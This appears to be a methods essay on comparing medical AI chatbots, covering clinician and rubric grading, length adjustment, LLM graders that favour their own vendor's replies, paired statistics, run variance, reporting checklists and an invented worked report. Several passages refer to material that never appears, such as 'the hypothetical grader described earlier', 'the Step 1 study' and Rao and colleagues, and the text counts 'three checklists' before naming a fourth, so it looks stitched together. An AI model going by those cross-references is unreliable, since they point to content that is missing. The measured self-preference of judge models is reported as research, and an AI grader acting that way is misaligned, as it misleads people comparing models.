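Clinicians can recognise a correct answer however it is worded, but they disagree with one another, and style affects their ratings. *Comparative evaluation of ChatGPT and gemini responses to patient-oriented questions* (Yilmaz Bozok, Acar and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 40 Turkish-language questions about breast cancer. Four surgeons rated the anonymised replies from 1 to 5 for scientific accuracy, clarity and freedom from unnecessary detail. The median overall score was 4.83 for GPT-5 and 4.33 for Gemini.

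Three of the four surgeons favored ChatGPT on accuracy, and the fourth saw no significant difference. Only one surgeon found ChatGPT significantly clearer, although the pooled difference in clarity was significant. All four marked Gemini down for unnecessary detail. Its replies averaged 244 words, compared with 170 for ChatGPT's. Gemini answered "Can men get breast cancer?" in 514 words and ChatGPT in 138. The overall score weights the three qualities equally, so a third of it rewards brevity.

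Even without names, the surgeons may have been able to tell the vendors apart, because Gemini's reply was longer on 35 of the 40 questions. The surgeons received the replies in two booklets at least a week apart. If each booklet held one model's replies, which the paper doesn't state, a surgeon who became stricter between booklets would have created a gap between the vendors' grades.

Another group of clinicians preferred Google's model to GPT-5 in the same month. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues, 2026) presents a form for rating replies in ten areas on a four-point scale. Four doctors used it to rate replies to 50 health questions from Reddit, and three pharmacy academics used it to rate replies to 20 professional questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than GPT-5 on references in both tests, on empathy in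 the Reddit test, and on completeness and safety in the pharmacy test. The largest difference in both tests was in references, and a line in the prompt might have changed that difference.

The grading can't explain the whole reversal, because the two studies used different Google models. But the surgeons' form rewarded brevity, while OMNI gives credit for completeness, empathy and citing sources.

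A form like OMNI may also undervalue clinicians' short answers. Doctors' answers to the Reddit questions drew at least 45% negative ratings in nine of the ten areas. Some of those answers may have been poor, but brevity may also have lowered their ratings. In *WHBench* (2026), a test on women's health, experts' answers averaged 94 words, while models typically wrote 200 to 500.

Disagreement between raters limits how small a gap a study can detect. Across OMNI's four test scenarios, which also covered images, videos and doctors' letters, two raters chose exactly the same option 31% to 53% of the time. Agreement rose to between 59% and 80% when Cornelisse and colleagues counted only whether each rating was positive, negative or "not applicable", so much of the disagreement was about degree.

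Yes-or-no criteria don't remove the problem. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan and had two physicians judge independently whether a reply met each criterion. They agreed on 75.6% of 911 judgements. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The physicians' kappa was 0.51, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

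### What a rubric catches and misses

A weighted rubric makes graders check for specific points, so they can spot omissions even in a fluent reply. Ismail, Chen and Merali (2026), in *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models*, gave GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro five difficult scenarios written by clinicians. The rubrics contained 184 criteria, weighted from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical). The pass rate is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. It averaged 0.38 for GPT, 0.47 for Claude and 0.37 for Gemini.

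| Criteria met (%) | Number of criteria | GPT 5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 1 (trivial) | 10 | 80 | 90 | 80 |
| Weight 2 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Weight 3 | 44 | 34 | 45 | 27 |
| Weight 4 | 21 | 38 | 38 | 24 |
| Weight 5 (critical) | 108 | 32 | 42 | 32 |

Every model failed the same 55 of the 108 critical criteria. Ismail and colleagues conclude that models perform worse on criteria with higher clinical priority, but the table supports a narrower claim. Pass rates were similar for weights 3, 4 and 5, so the difference depends on 11 criteria of weight 1 or 2. One scenario, a twin pregnancy with pre-eclampsia and severe asthma, accounts for 33 of the 55 shared failures. In the other four scenarios, every model failed the same 22 of 70 critical criteria (31%).

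The researchers kept only scenarios on which the three models averaged below 0.60, so the low pass rates are partly a result of selection. They also say that five tasks are too few to draw statistical conclusions about how the models rank, even though Claude led on four.

Cautious answers can lose points, as they did in the asthma scenario. The rubric required replies to say that labetalol, a blood pressure drug, is relatively contraindicated in asthma, meaning a doctor has to weigh its benefits against the risk. All three models missed the criterion because they ruled the drug out.

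Rubrics miss errors that their writers did not foresee. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, took replies from OpenAI's o3, planted one clinical error in a copy of each, and scored both versions with the same rubric. Clinicians reviewed a sample, and in 80% of their judgements the error could change diagnosis or treatment. On HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and a third test, the two versions most often tied.

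Farrow and colleagues measured the share of pairs in which the original scored higher, counting each tie as half. A rubric that can't tell the versions apart gets 0.5. HealthBench got 0.599, and HealthBench Professional was close to 0.5. Wrong doses and wrong thresholds were among the errors the rubrics caught least often, so a model that makes more of these errors than its rivals could lose few points for them.

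Rubrics also tend to reward length, because a longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion. The length adjustment for HealthBench scores is meant to offset this. As the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) explains, it is

$$s_{\text{adjusted}} = s - c\,(\ell - 2000)$$

where *s* is the score from 0 to 1, *ℓ* is the reply's length in characters, and *c* is 0.0000784 on HealthBench Hard. Every 1,000 characters above 2,000 cost 7.84 points on a 100-point scale, and shorter replies gain at the same rate.

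Adjusting scores for reply length can reverse a ranking. On HealthBench Hard, the medical model KMed-31B averaged about 4,100 characters per reply and scored 25.3 after adjustment, while GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 1,700 characters and scored 41.2. Undoing the adjustment gives about 41.7 for KMed-31B and 38.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the adjustment moves KMed-31B from about three points ahead to about 16 behind. Neither set of scores is wrong, but they measure different things, so a paper that reports only one should say which.

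### Language models as graders

Tests with thousands of replies usually rely on an LLM grader. The usual defence is that such graders agree with clinicians about as well as clinicians agree with each other.

On HealthBench, macro-F1 measures how well a grader's verdicts match those of physicians. F1 combines how often a grader is right when it gives a particular verdict and what share of the cases deserving that verdict it finds. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", and random verdicts score about 0.5. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) reports that HealthBench's GPT-4.1 grader scored 0.709, close to the agreement between physicians. *MeditronFO* (2026) tested Google's open model Gemma 4 31B as a grader on 29,511 of HealthBench's physician judgements. Gemma scored 0.698, compared with 0.672 for the physicians.

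These results show that LLM graders are usable, but matching physicians is a weak standard when physicians score only 0.672 against one another. The figures also average over all replies, so a grader could match the physicians overall and still favor one vendor.

Agreement was much higher in the study by Ismail and colleagues, where each of the three tested models also served as a grader. The GPT grader matched the experts on 92.8% of 552 verdicts, the Gemini grader on 93.7% and the Claude grader on 94.6%. The experts' verdict was "met" in only 211 cases (38%), so a grader that always answered "not met" would have agreed with them 62% of the time. If the graders answered "met" about as often as the experts did, kappa would be 0.85 to 0.88, far above the 0.51 between Hisada's physicians.

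Narrow, specific criteria may explain some of that difference, but the procedure may explain more. When at least two graders disagreed with the expert on a criterion, the researchers asked the expert to review it again. If they calculated agreement after this step, some experts had already moved their verdicts closer to the graders'.

Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) used a jury of three models to grade replies in MedHELM, a medical counterpart of Stanford's HELM. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B each rated the replies for accuracy, completeness and clarity, and the jury's score was the average of their ratings. Agreement between the jury and clinicians was 0.47, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.43 between clinicians.

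That small lead is weak evidence that the jury can replace clinicians. The check covered only 56 items from two of the 13 open-ended tests, and the jury's confidence interval runs from 0.10 to 0.69. Bedi and colleagues also compared the jury with the average of several clinicians' ratings, but compared individual clinicians with each other in pairs. This favors the jury because averages vary less than single ratings.

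The jury's agreement with clinicians also differed by task. On clinical notes, it was 0.31, below the 0.46 between clinicians and the 0.45 of ROUGE-L, a simple count of shared wording. On patients' questions, it was 0.63, above the clinicians' 0.52 but below the 0.67 of BERTScore, which compares meaning. None of these differences is reliable with so few items. All three jurors were also among the nine models that MedHELM ranked.

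Changing the grader can change both scores and rankings. In *MeditronFO*, Gemma was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria and stricter on its 34 consensus criteria, so no single correction can convert one grader's scores into the other's. OpenAI reports a length-adjusted score of 31.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol on HealthBench Hard, ten points below the figure in the KMed-31B report. Different graders might explain part of this gap, although the model snapshot and settings may also differ.

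*ClinConsensus* compared two graders on the same 11 models. One grader, GPT-5.1, was stricter than the other on every model. The rank correlation between their orderings (Kendall's tau) was 0.636, so they ranked about 10 of the 55 possible pairs of models in opposite order.

### Graders that prefer their own vendor

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence of vendor bias. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions that US physicians had asked at work. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model wrote them.

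A model may rank its own reply first because that reply is the best. To separate quality from bias, Ansari and colleagues compared verdicts on the same reply:

$$\text{bias} = \text{average rank from the other seven judges} - \text{rank from its own model}$$

All eight judges favored their own replies, by 1.22 places on average. The bias was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol (2.94 places) and GPT-5.6 Terra (2.22). The published averages and biases imply these ranks, where 1 is best:

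| Model | Average rank from itself | Average rank from the other seven |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 |

Claude Opus 5 ranks first whether or not each model's own vote is counted. GPT-5.6 Sol has a better average rank than Claude Sonnet 5 across all eight judges (4.30 to 4.39, where lower is better), but falls behind it when each model's own vote is excluded. OpenAI's models are the most common judges in medical benchmarks, according to a review that Ansari and colleagues cite.

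The bias persisted with the vendors' names hidden, at 1.24 places on 200 questions, and fell slightly to 1.15 when the names were shown. It was about the same without a rubric (1.26 places on 100 questions). The judges probably respond to familiar style or reasoning habits. A 2025 study by Wataoka and colleagues, also cited in the paper, found that GPT-4 favored its own replies and that judges prefer text that is more predictable to them.

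Raw scores can hide a judge's bias toward its own replies. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own replies 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, yet it ranked them above 94% of their competitors because it scored the other models even more strictly.

Longer replies also did better. Among replies to the same question, doubling the length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places, after adjusting for which model wrote the reply. This doesn't prove bias, because longer replies may contain more useful detail, but Ansari and colleagues cite an experiment in which long replies kept high scores even when paired with unrelated questions.

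The physicians' review of these replies is incomplete, so nobody knows yet which judges agree most closely with clinical opinion. A judge that disagrees with the other seven could be right, but a vendor comparison shouldn't depend on the grades of a single judge that is also one of the models being compared.

### A grading procedure

The researchers should write the rubric before anyone sees a reply, starting from a guideline or a clinician's model answer, and have a second clinician check the criteria and weights. Where a dose or threshold matters, the rubric should state the correct value, because graders caught planted errors less often with general criteria such as "is accurate" than with specific ones. Graders should also answer an open question about whether each reply contains anything that could harm the patient. The researchers should report those errors separately, so that points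 for completeness can't cancel them out.

The researchers decide in advance whether brevity counts toward the score, and they report each model's average reply length. If they adjust scores for length, they publish the unadjusted scores too.

Before grading, a script removes model names and phrases that identify the vendor, and turns headings, bold text, bullets and tables into plain text. It then shuffles the replies so that no rater sees one model's replies in a block. In an as-delivered comparison, the formatting should stay because it is part of the product. Grading a sample with and without formatting would show how much it affects the grades.

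At least two clinicians should rate every reply independently, after a practice session on pilot replies. In OMNI, 13 of 15 raters found such a session with worked examples helpful. A third clinician settles disagreements, but the study reports the raters' agreement before that step.

Raw agreement and kappa can differ widely. Suppose two raters each mark 94 of 100 criteria as met, and agree on 90 of those and on two that are not met. Their raw agreement is 92%, but kappa is only 0.29 because it corrects for chance, and two raters who mark almost everything as met will usually agree by chance. *EvidenceAgentBench* therefore reports macro-F1 and Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to this problem and is 0.91 in the example.

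If the test is too large for clinicians to grade in full, three LLM graders from different companies can do the rest, preferably companies with no model in the comparison. If that is impossible, it is safer to publish the ranking from every grader and treat a lead as unproven if it depends on one of them. Discarding each grader's verdicts on its own vendor's replies is not enough, because the models would then be graded by different sets of graders, some stricter than others. Grading a sample twice shows how stable the verdicts are. Regrading the same answers changed 7.3% of verdicts in the test by Hisada and colleagues.

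Clinicians should then check a random sample of the LLM graders' verdicts for each vendor, because an overall error rate can hide a difference. The hypothetical grader described earlier, which rejects 5% of correct answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones, turns a true score of 92% into 88%. If it rejected 12% of the correct answers from a second, equally accurate model, perhaps because that model hedges more, the second model would score 82%. If *q* is the recorded score, *u* the share of correct answers rejected and *v* the share of wrong answers accepted, the true score is

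$$\frac{q - v}{1 - u - v}$$

The formula gives 92% for both models when it uses each model's own error rates, but using one pooled rate for both would leave the false gap in place. The correction depends on accurate estimates of *u* and *v*, so the sample should include several hundred verdicts per vendor, with enough wrong answers among them to estimate *v*.

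## Analysing and reporting the results

The choice of statistical test can determine whether a gap between two models counts as statistically significant. In a hypothetical test of 200 vignettes, Model A diagnoses 170 correctly (85%) and Model B 156 (78%). A test that treats the two scores as coming from separate sets of vignettes gives a p-value of about 0.07. A test that accounts for both models seeing the same vignettes gives 0.024. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the models were equally accurate, and researchers usually call a result statistically significant when it is below 0.05.

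### Intervals and the paired test

Each score is an estimate, because another 200 vignettes of the same kind would give a slightly different one. If *p* is the recorded accuracy and *n* the number of cases, the 95% confidence interval is approximately

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of the 95% confidence intervals would contain the true accuracy. Model A's interval runs from 80% to 90% and Model B's from 72% to 84%. The normal-approximation formula fails near 0% and 100%, and gives a perfect score an interval of zero width. The Wilson interval, which most statistical software offers, gives 98% to 100% for a model that gets all 200 cases right.

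The two models' intervals overlap, but that doesn't make the gap noise. Both models faced the same easy and hard cases, so the luck of the draw affected both scores. The paired results show how often the models differed:

| Cases | Model B right | Model B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model A right | 146 | 24 |
| Model A wrong | 10 | 20 |

McNemar's test uses only the 34 cases on which one model was right and the other wrong. The other 166 can't favor either model. If the models were equally accurate, each of the 34 would be as likely to go to A as to B, like a coin toss. The exact p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as 24 to 10:

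$$2\sum_{k=0}^{10}\binom{34}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{34} = 0.024$$

If *b* is the number of cases that only A got right and *c* the number that only B got right, the gap and its approximate 95% interval are

$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

This gives 7.0 points, with an interval from 1.4 to 12.6. Model A is probably better, but the study gives only a rough estimate of how much better.

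Readers can't run this test from the totals alone. Scores of 170 and 156 could also come from a split of 14 to 0 (p = 0.0001) or 44 to 30 (p ≈ 0.13). A paper should therefore publish the paired counts or, better, the result for every case.

### How many cases a small gap needs

Flagship models often score within a few points of each other. The number of cases needed to detect a gap depends on its size, *d*, and on the share of cases that only one of the two models gets right, *D*. For an 80% chance of finding a significant difference, it is roughly

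$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,D}{d^2}$$

| Share of cases that only one model gets right | Cases needed to detect a three-point gap |
|---|---|
| 5% | 440 |
| 10% | 870 |
| 17% (as in the invented test) | 1,480 |

A pilot can be used to estimate *D*. If two studies each tested one model on separate questions, with true accuracies of 85% and 82%, they would need about 2,400 cases each to detect the difference. This is one reason not to compare scores from different papers.

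Detecting even the seven-point gap takes about 270 cases. With 200, a study would miss a true gap of that size more than a third of the time. Small studies that find a significant gap also tend to exaggerate it, because only an unusually large observed gap passes the threshold.

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that two models are equal. *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots* put 61 questions about bacterial vaginosis to five chatbots. A paired analysis found no overall difference in safety, but the confidence intervals were wide and every chatbot gave some unsafe or misleading content. According to the paper, the results establish neither equivalent safety nor a stable ranking. To show equivalence, researchers should set in advance the largest difference that wouldn't matter to patients, then check that the whole confidence interval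 for the difference falls within that limit.

### Variation between runs

A model can score differently on the same cases from one run to the next. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't fully prevent this, because the way a provider groups requests can also affect the output, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes.

How much repeated runs help depends on the claim. NIST's *New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Suppose that a model answers *n* cases *K* times each. The variance of its average score, as an estimate of generalized accuracy, is

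$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nK}$$

Here $\sigma_b^2$ measures how much the model's chance of success differs between cases, and $\sigma_w^2$ measures how much its results vary between runs on the same case. Extra runs per case shrink only the second term.

Two more invented models each have a true accuracy of 80%. Model C gets the same 160 of 200 cases right on every run, while Model D has an 80% chance of getting each case right. Model D's score has a margin of error of about 5.5 points on one run and 2.5 points when averaged over five. Repeating the test doesn't change Model C's score, so its margin of error as an estimate of accuracy on other patients stays at about 5.5 points.

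A hospital's clinicians can learn which cases Model C gets wrong and check those, but Model D's errors could occur on any case. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) makes this point about AI agents and recommends running each task several times. In the researchers' own non-medical tests of 14 models, with five runs per task, reliability improved much less than accuracy between early 2024 and late 2025.

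Some clinical studies now include repeated runs. *Performance and reliability of large language models* ran ten models five times each on a 300-statement hand surgery exam and collected 15,000 responses, but the analysis still has to reflect that the exam has only 300 statements. If Models A and B each repeated their own answers in all five runs, counting every run as a new case would turn the split of 24 to 10 into 120 to 50. The p-value would fall from 0.024 to less than one in a million, with no new information about patients. Researchers should average the runs within each case before comparing the models.

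*Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice* tested 45 vignettes ten times with each of ten models and three prompts. For a model that answered consistently and was 80% accurate, the margin of error for new vignettes would still be about 12 percentage points.

The rule for combining runs can also change the score. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of diagnosing each case correctly on each run. Over three independent runs, its average accuracy is 60%, a majority vote gives 65%, and counting a case as correct if any run was right gives 94%. Park, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports*, ask researchers to state and explain their rule. In one of their examples, researchers comparing GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision asked each model for three diagnoses five times per case and counted the case as correct if the right one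 appeared. Each model could therefore offer up to 15 diagnoses per case.

Consistency figures from different studies are hard to compare. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, a review of 31 studies, reports that 32% of ChatGPT's responses were fully consistent across repeated queries in one study, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 100% consistent in another. The studies differed in more than the model, so these figures don't show that Claude is more consistent.

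### Grouped questions and many models

Questions about the same patient tend to be right or wrong together, so they provide less information than the same number of questions about different patients. In the study by Rao and colleagues, each run covered 258 questions, but they came from only 29 vignettes. If each patient has *m* questions and the correlation between their results is *ρ*, the effective number of independent questions is

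$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

If 200 questions are spread over 40 patients, and results for the same patient have a correlation of 0.3, the questions provide about as much information as 91 independent ones. The margin of error for a score of 85% then grows from about five percentage points to seven. Researchers can account for this by resampling whole patients instead of single questions when they calculate the confidence interval, or by using a mixed model, a regression that allows for differences between patients.

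Comparing many models also raises the risk of finding a difference by chance. Five models make ten pairs, and 21 make 210. If five models were equally accurate and their ten tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 40%. The tests share data, so the exact figure differs, but the risk remains.

Researchers can start with Cochran's Q test, which extends McNemar's test to three or more models. If the test shows a difference, they can compare pairs of models using the Holm correction, which compares the smallest of ten p-values with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, and so on. The p-value of 0.024 for model A against model B would not be significant if it were the smallest of ten. It would be significant without correction only if the researchers had chosen A against B as their main comparison before testing.

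Few studies correct for multiple comparisons. Suh, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, reviewed 246 radiology papers, 82 of which compared three or more readers (models or people). Only 15 of the 82 adjusted their p-values, and 11 used a statistical method designed for multiple comparisons.

### Weighing errors by harm

Accuracy counts every error equally, so the more dangerous model can rank first. Suppose the 200 vignettes were instead a triage test in which each reply classifies the case as an emergency or a non-emergency, and 40 of the cases are emergencies. Sensitivity is the share of emergencies the model recognises, and specificity is the share of non-emergencies it classifies correctly.

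| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies recognised | 28 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| Non-emergencies recognised | 142 of 160 | 118 of 160 |
| Sensitivity | 70% | 95% |
| Specificity | 89% | 74% |
| Accuracy | 85% | 78% |

The totals and the split of 24 to 10 are the same as before. But the ten cases that only Model B got right are all emergencies, and the 24 that only Model A got right are all false alarms by Model B. Model A missed 12 emergencies and Model B missed two.

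If missing an emergency is *w* times as harmful as a false alarm, the total harm is 12*w* + 18 for Model A and 2*w* + 42 for Model B. Model B does less harm whenever *w* is above 2.4, and few clinicians would set it lower than that.

The threshold also depends on how common emergencies are. Emergencies make up 20% of the test, but they might make up only 2% of the questions people ask a chatbot. At that rate, for every 1,000 questions, Model A would miss six emergencies and raise 110 false alarms, while Model B would miss one and raise 257. Model B would do less harm only if a missed emergency were more than about 29 times as bad as a false alarm. Clinicians should agree on a range of weights before anyone sees the results, and the paper should show whether the ranking changes within that range.

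Sensitivity here is based on only 40 emergency cases, so its intervals are wide, at 55% to 82% for Model A and 83% to 99% for Model B. A safety claim needs enough emergency cases as well as enough vignettes overall.

For diagnosis, clinicians who don't know which model wrote a reply can likewise rate how much harm each wrong answer could cause. Princeton University's comment recommends reporting worst-case outcomes and the spread of severity alongside the average, because an average can hide rare but catastrophic failures.

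### What the reporting standards ask for

Three checklists cover medical studies of language models. The first, TRIPOD-LLM, was published online in July 2024 as an extension of a guideline for prediction models. It has 19 main items and 50 subitems, some of which apply only to certain kinds of study. MI-CLEAR-LLM followed in September 2024 and deals only with how researchers choose, access and query a model. Park and colleagues updated it in 2025 to cover APIs and models that researchers run themselves.

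CHART is the reporting guideline that best fits studies that ask chatbots for health advice. The CHART Collaborative's *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (2025) lists its 12 items and 39 subitems, which the group developed through a survey of 531 people and meetings of a 48-member panel. Six journals published the guideline at the same time, according to the EQUATOR Network's *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies* (2025).

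The fourth standard, NIST AI 800-2, is voluntary and covers automated benchmark tests in any field. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presented its public draft in January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. According to Princeton's comment, the draft advises evaluators to document their protocol settings, consider publishing results for each item as well as totals, and qualify their claims. The draft treats releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice. The International Network's guide of July 2026, which builds on the draft, gives a more specific list of what to record.

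| Standard | Model version | Prompts | Dates | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHART | Name, version identifier, and date of release or last update | Full prompts and how the team developed them | Day, month and year of queries, with city and country | Access route and use of separate chats, but no item on temperature or reasoning effort |
| TRIPOD-LLM | Name and version | Prompt engineering, including consistency of outputs | Last date of the model's training | Seed, temperature and maximum length |
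| MI-CLEAR-LLM | Name and version, ideally the snapshot | Text that readers can copy and run, with a summary of revisions | Date of access for proprietary models, and training cut-off if known | Temperature, number of attempts and rule for combining them |
| International Network's guide, building on NIST AI 800-2 | Version and provider | Prompt templates | Timestamps in the logs | Inference and scoring settings, and code version |

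CHART also covers how researchers chose the sample size, whether raters knew which chatbot they were judging, and whether any responses were potentially harmful. MI-CLEAR-LLM is stronger on run settings, so researchers comparing vendors would benefit from using both. Neither lists reasoning effort, but the International Network's guide does.

A completed checklist can make a study's weaknesses easy to find, but it doesn't make the study sound. The CHART Collaborative describes CHART as a reporting guideline, not a tool for judging quality. One completed form, *Appendix A. CHART Checklist and Methodological Diagram*, covers free web versions of ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek R1, Grok-3 and Copilot. The researchers collected the answers between 24 January and 24 April 2025 and repeated no queries. The form lists the version of Copilot as "not specified", and "ChatGPT-4o" doesn't identify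 a snapshot either, since Park and colleagues list three snapshots of GPT-4o that a chat app could have used without notice.

A checklist can also prompt researchers to state their claim clearly. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses* compared five chatbots on vegetarian and vegan nutrition. It followed the CHART checklist and stated that it was comparing products as users see them, not only the underlying models.

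### How often studies comply

Most published studies leave out basic details. The CHART Collaborative's review of 137 studies found that fewer than 40% reported key parts of their query strategy, such as the date or the number of prompts. Suh and colleagues' audit, which covers radiology papers published between the release of ChatGPT and the end of 2024, gives the most detailed figures:

| Detail reported | Share of 246 studies |
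|---|---|
| Name of the model | 100% |
| Full prompts | 41.1% |
| Date of access | 35.8% |
| Exact model version | 27.6% |
| Number of attempts per question | 22.8% |
| Temperature or similar settings | 16.7% |

The share of studies giving full prompts fell from 51.6% before TRIPOD-LLM appeared to 30.3% afterwards. Much of the drop is explained by a rise in studies giving only sample prompts, from 25.8% to 40.2%. The audit can't show whether the checklist works, because its later group covers barely five months and many of those papers probably report research finished before TRIPOD-LLM came out. A fair test would need papers from 2026.

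Other reviews found similar omissions. In the tumor board review, 23 of 31 studies described their prompts well enough to reproduce, but only three fully reported settings such as temperature. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied TRIPOD-LLM to the studies it reviewed and found that they often omitted model and prompt details and seldom shared code. *Performance of large language models in the Chinese National Medical Licensing Examinations* lists differences in model versions, prompts and available data among the reasons results are hard to compare across papers.

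The model snapshot, prompt and reasoning setting can create a gap between vendors, so readers who don't know them can't tell whether Gemini scored below GPT-4 because it was worse at medicine or because of the setup. Reporting complete denominators would also have revealed the mismatch in the Step 1 study.

### A completed report

The table below reports the invented diagnosis test. Model B refused nine of the 200 cases, including the two that Model A refused, so both models answered the other 191. On those, Model A was right 164 times and Model B 156 times, a gap of 4.2 points (interval −1.2 to 9.6, paired p = 0.18). Almost half of Model A's lead over all 200 cases therefore comes from Model B's refusals. The results support the claim that a hospital using the API without a fallback would get more correct answers from Model A, but they don't establish that Model A has more medical knowledge.

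The last row gives a date for re-testing because a result applies only to the versions tested.

| Item | Entry for the invented test |
|---|---|
| Claim | Through the API with no fallback, Model A names the correct diagnosis more often than Model B on short primary-care vignettes. This was the only planned comparison. |
| Snapshots and dates | model-a-2026-08-20 and model-b-2026-09-03, tested 2–4 November 2026 |
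| Access route | Vendors' APIs, with a new session for each case, no system prompt and no web search |
| Prompts | One shared prompt, written by clinicians before the test and printed in full, with room to reason before a final answer line |
| Settings | Default temperature; default reasoning effort (A medium, B high); limit of 32,000 tokens; results at highest effort in the appendix |
| Runs | Three per case, with the first fixed in advance as the main result. Correct: A 170, 168, 171; B 156, 159, 154 |
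| Refusals | A: 2 declined by the model. B: 2 declined by the model, 7 blocked by a classifier |
| Unreadable answers | A: 3 at first, 0 after a repair request. B: 8 at first, 2 after. No misread answers in 100 hand-checked replies per model |
| Raw accuracy | A 85.0% (170/200); B 78.0% (156/200) |
| Answered-only accuracy | A 85.9% (170/198); B 81.7% (156/191). On the 191 cases both answered: A 85.9%; B 81.7% |
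| Blended accuracy | A 85.0% (no fallback); B 80.5% (its fallback model got 5 of the 7 blocked cases right) |
| Graders | Two clinicians, blind to the model, with a third settling disagreements. Raw agreement 93%, kappa 0.77 |
| Harmful errors | Wrong answers that clinicians rated as likely to cause serious harm: A 5, B 6 |
| Intervals | A 80–90%; B 72–84%. Gap 7.0 points (1.4 to 12.6), exact paired p = 0.024, from 24 cases right only for A and 10 only for B |
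| Case-level data | Every reply, stop reason and score is public. The journal holds the vignettes until the re-test |
| Re-test | 1 June 2027, or earlier if a vendor retires either snapshot or changes Model B's classifier |
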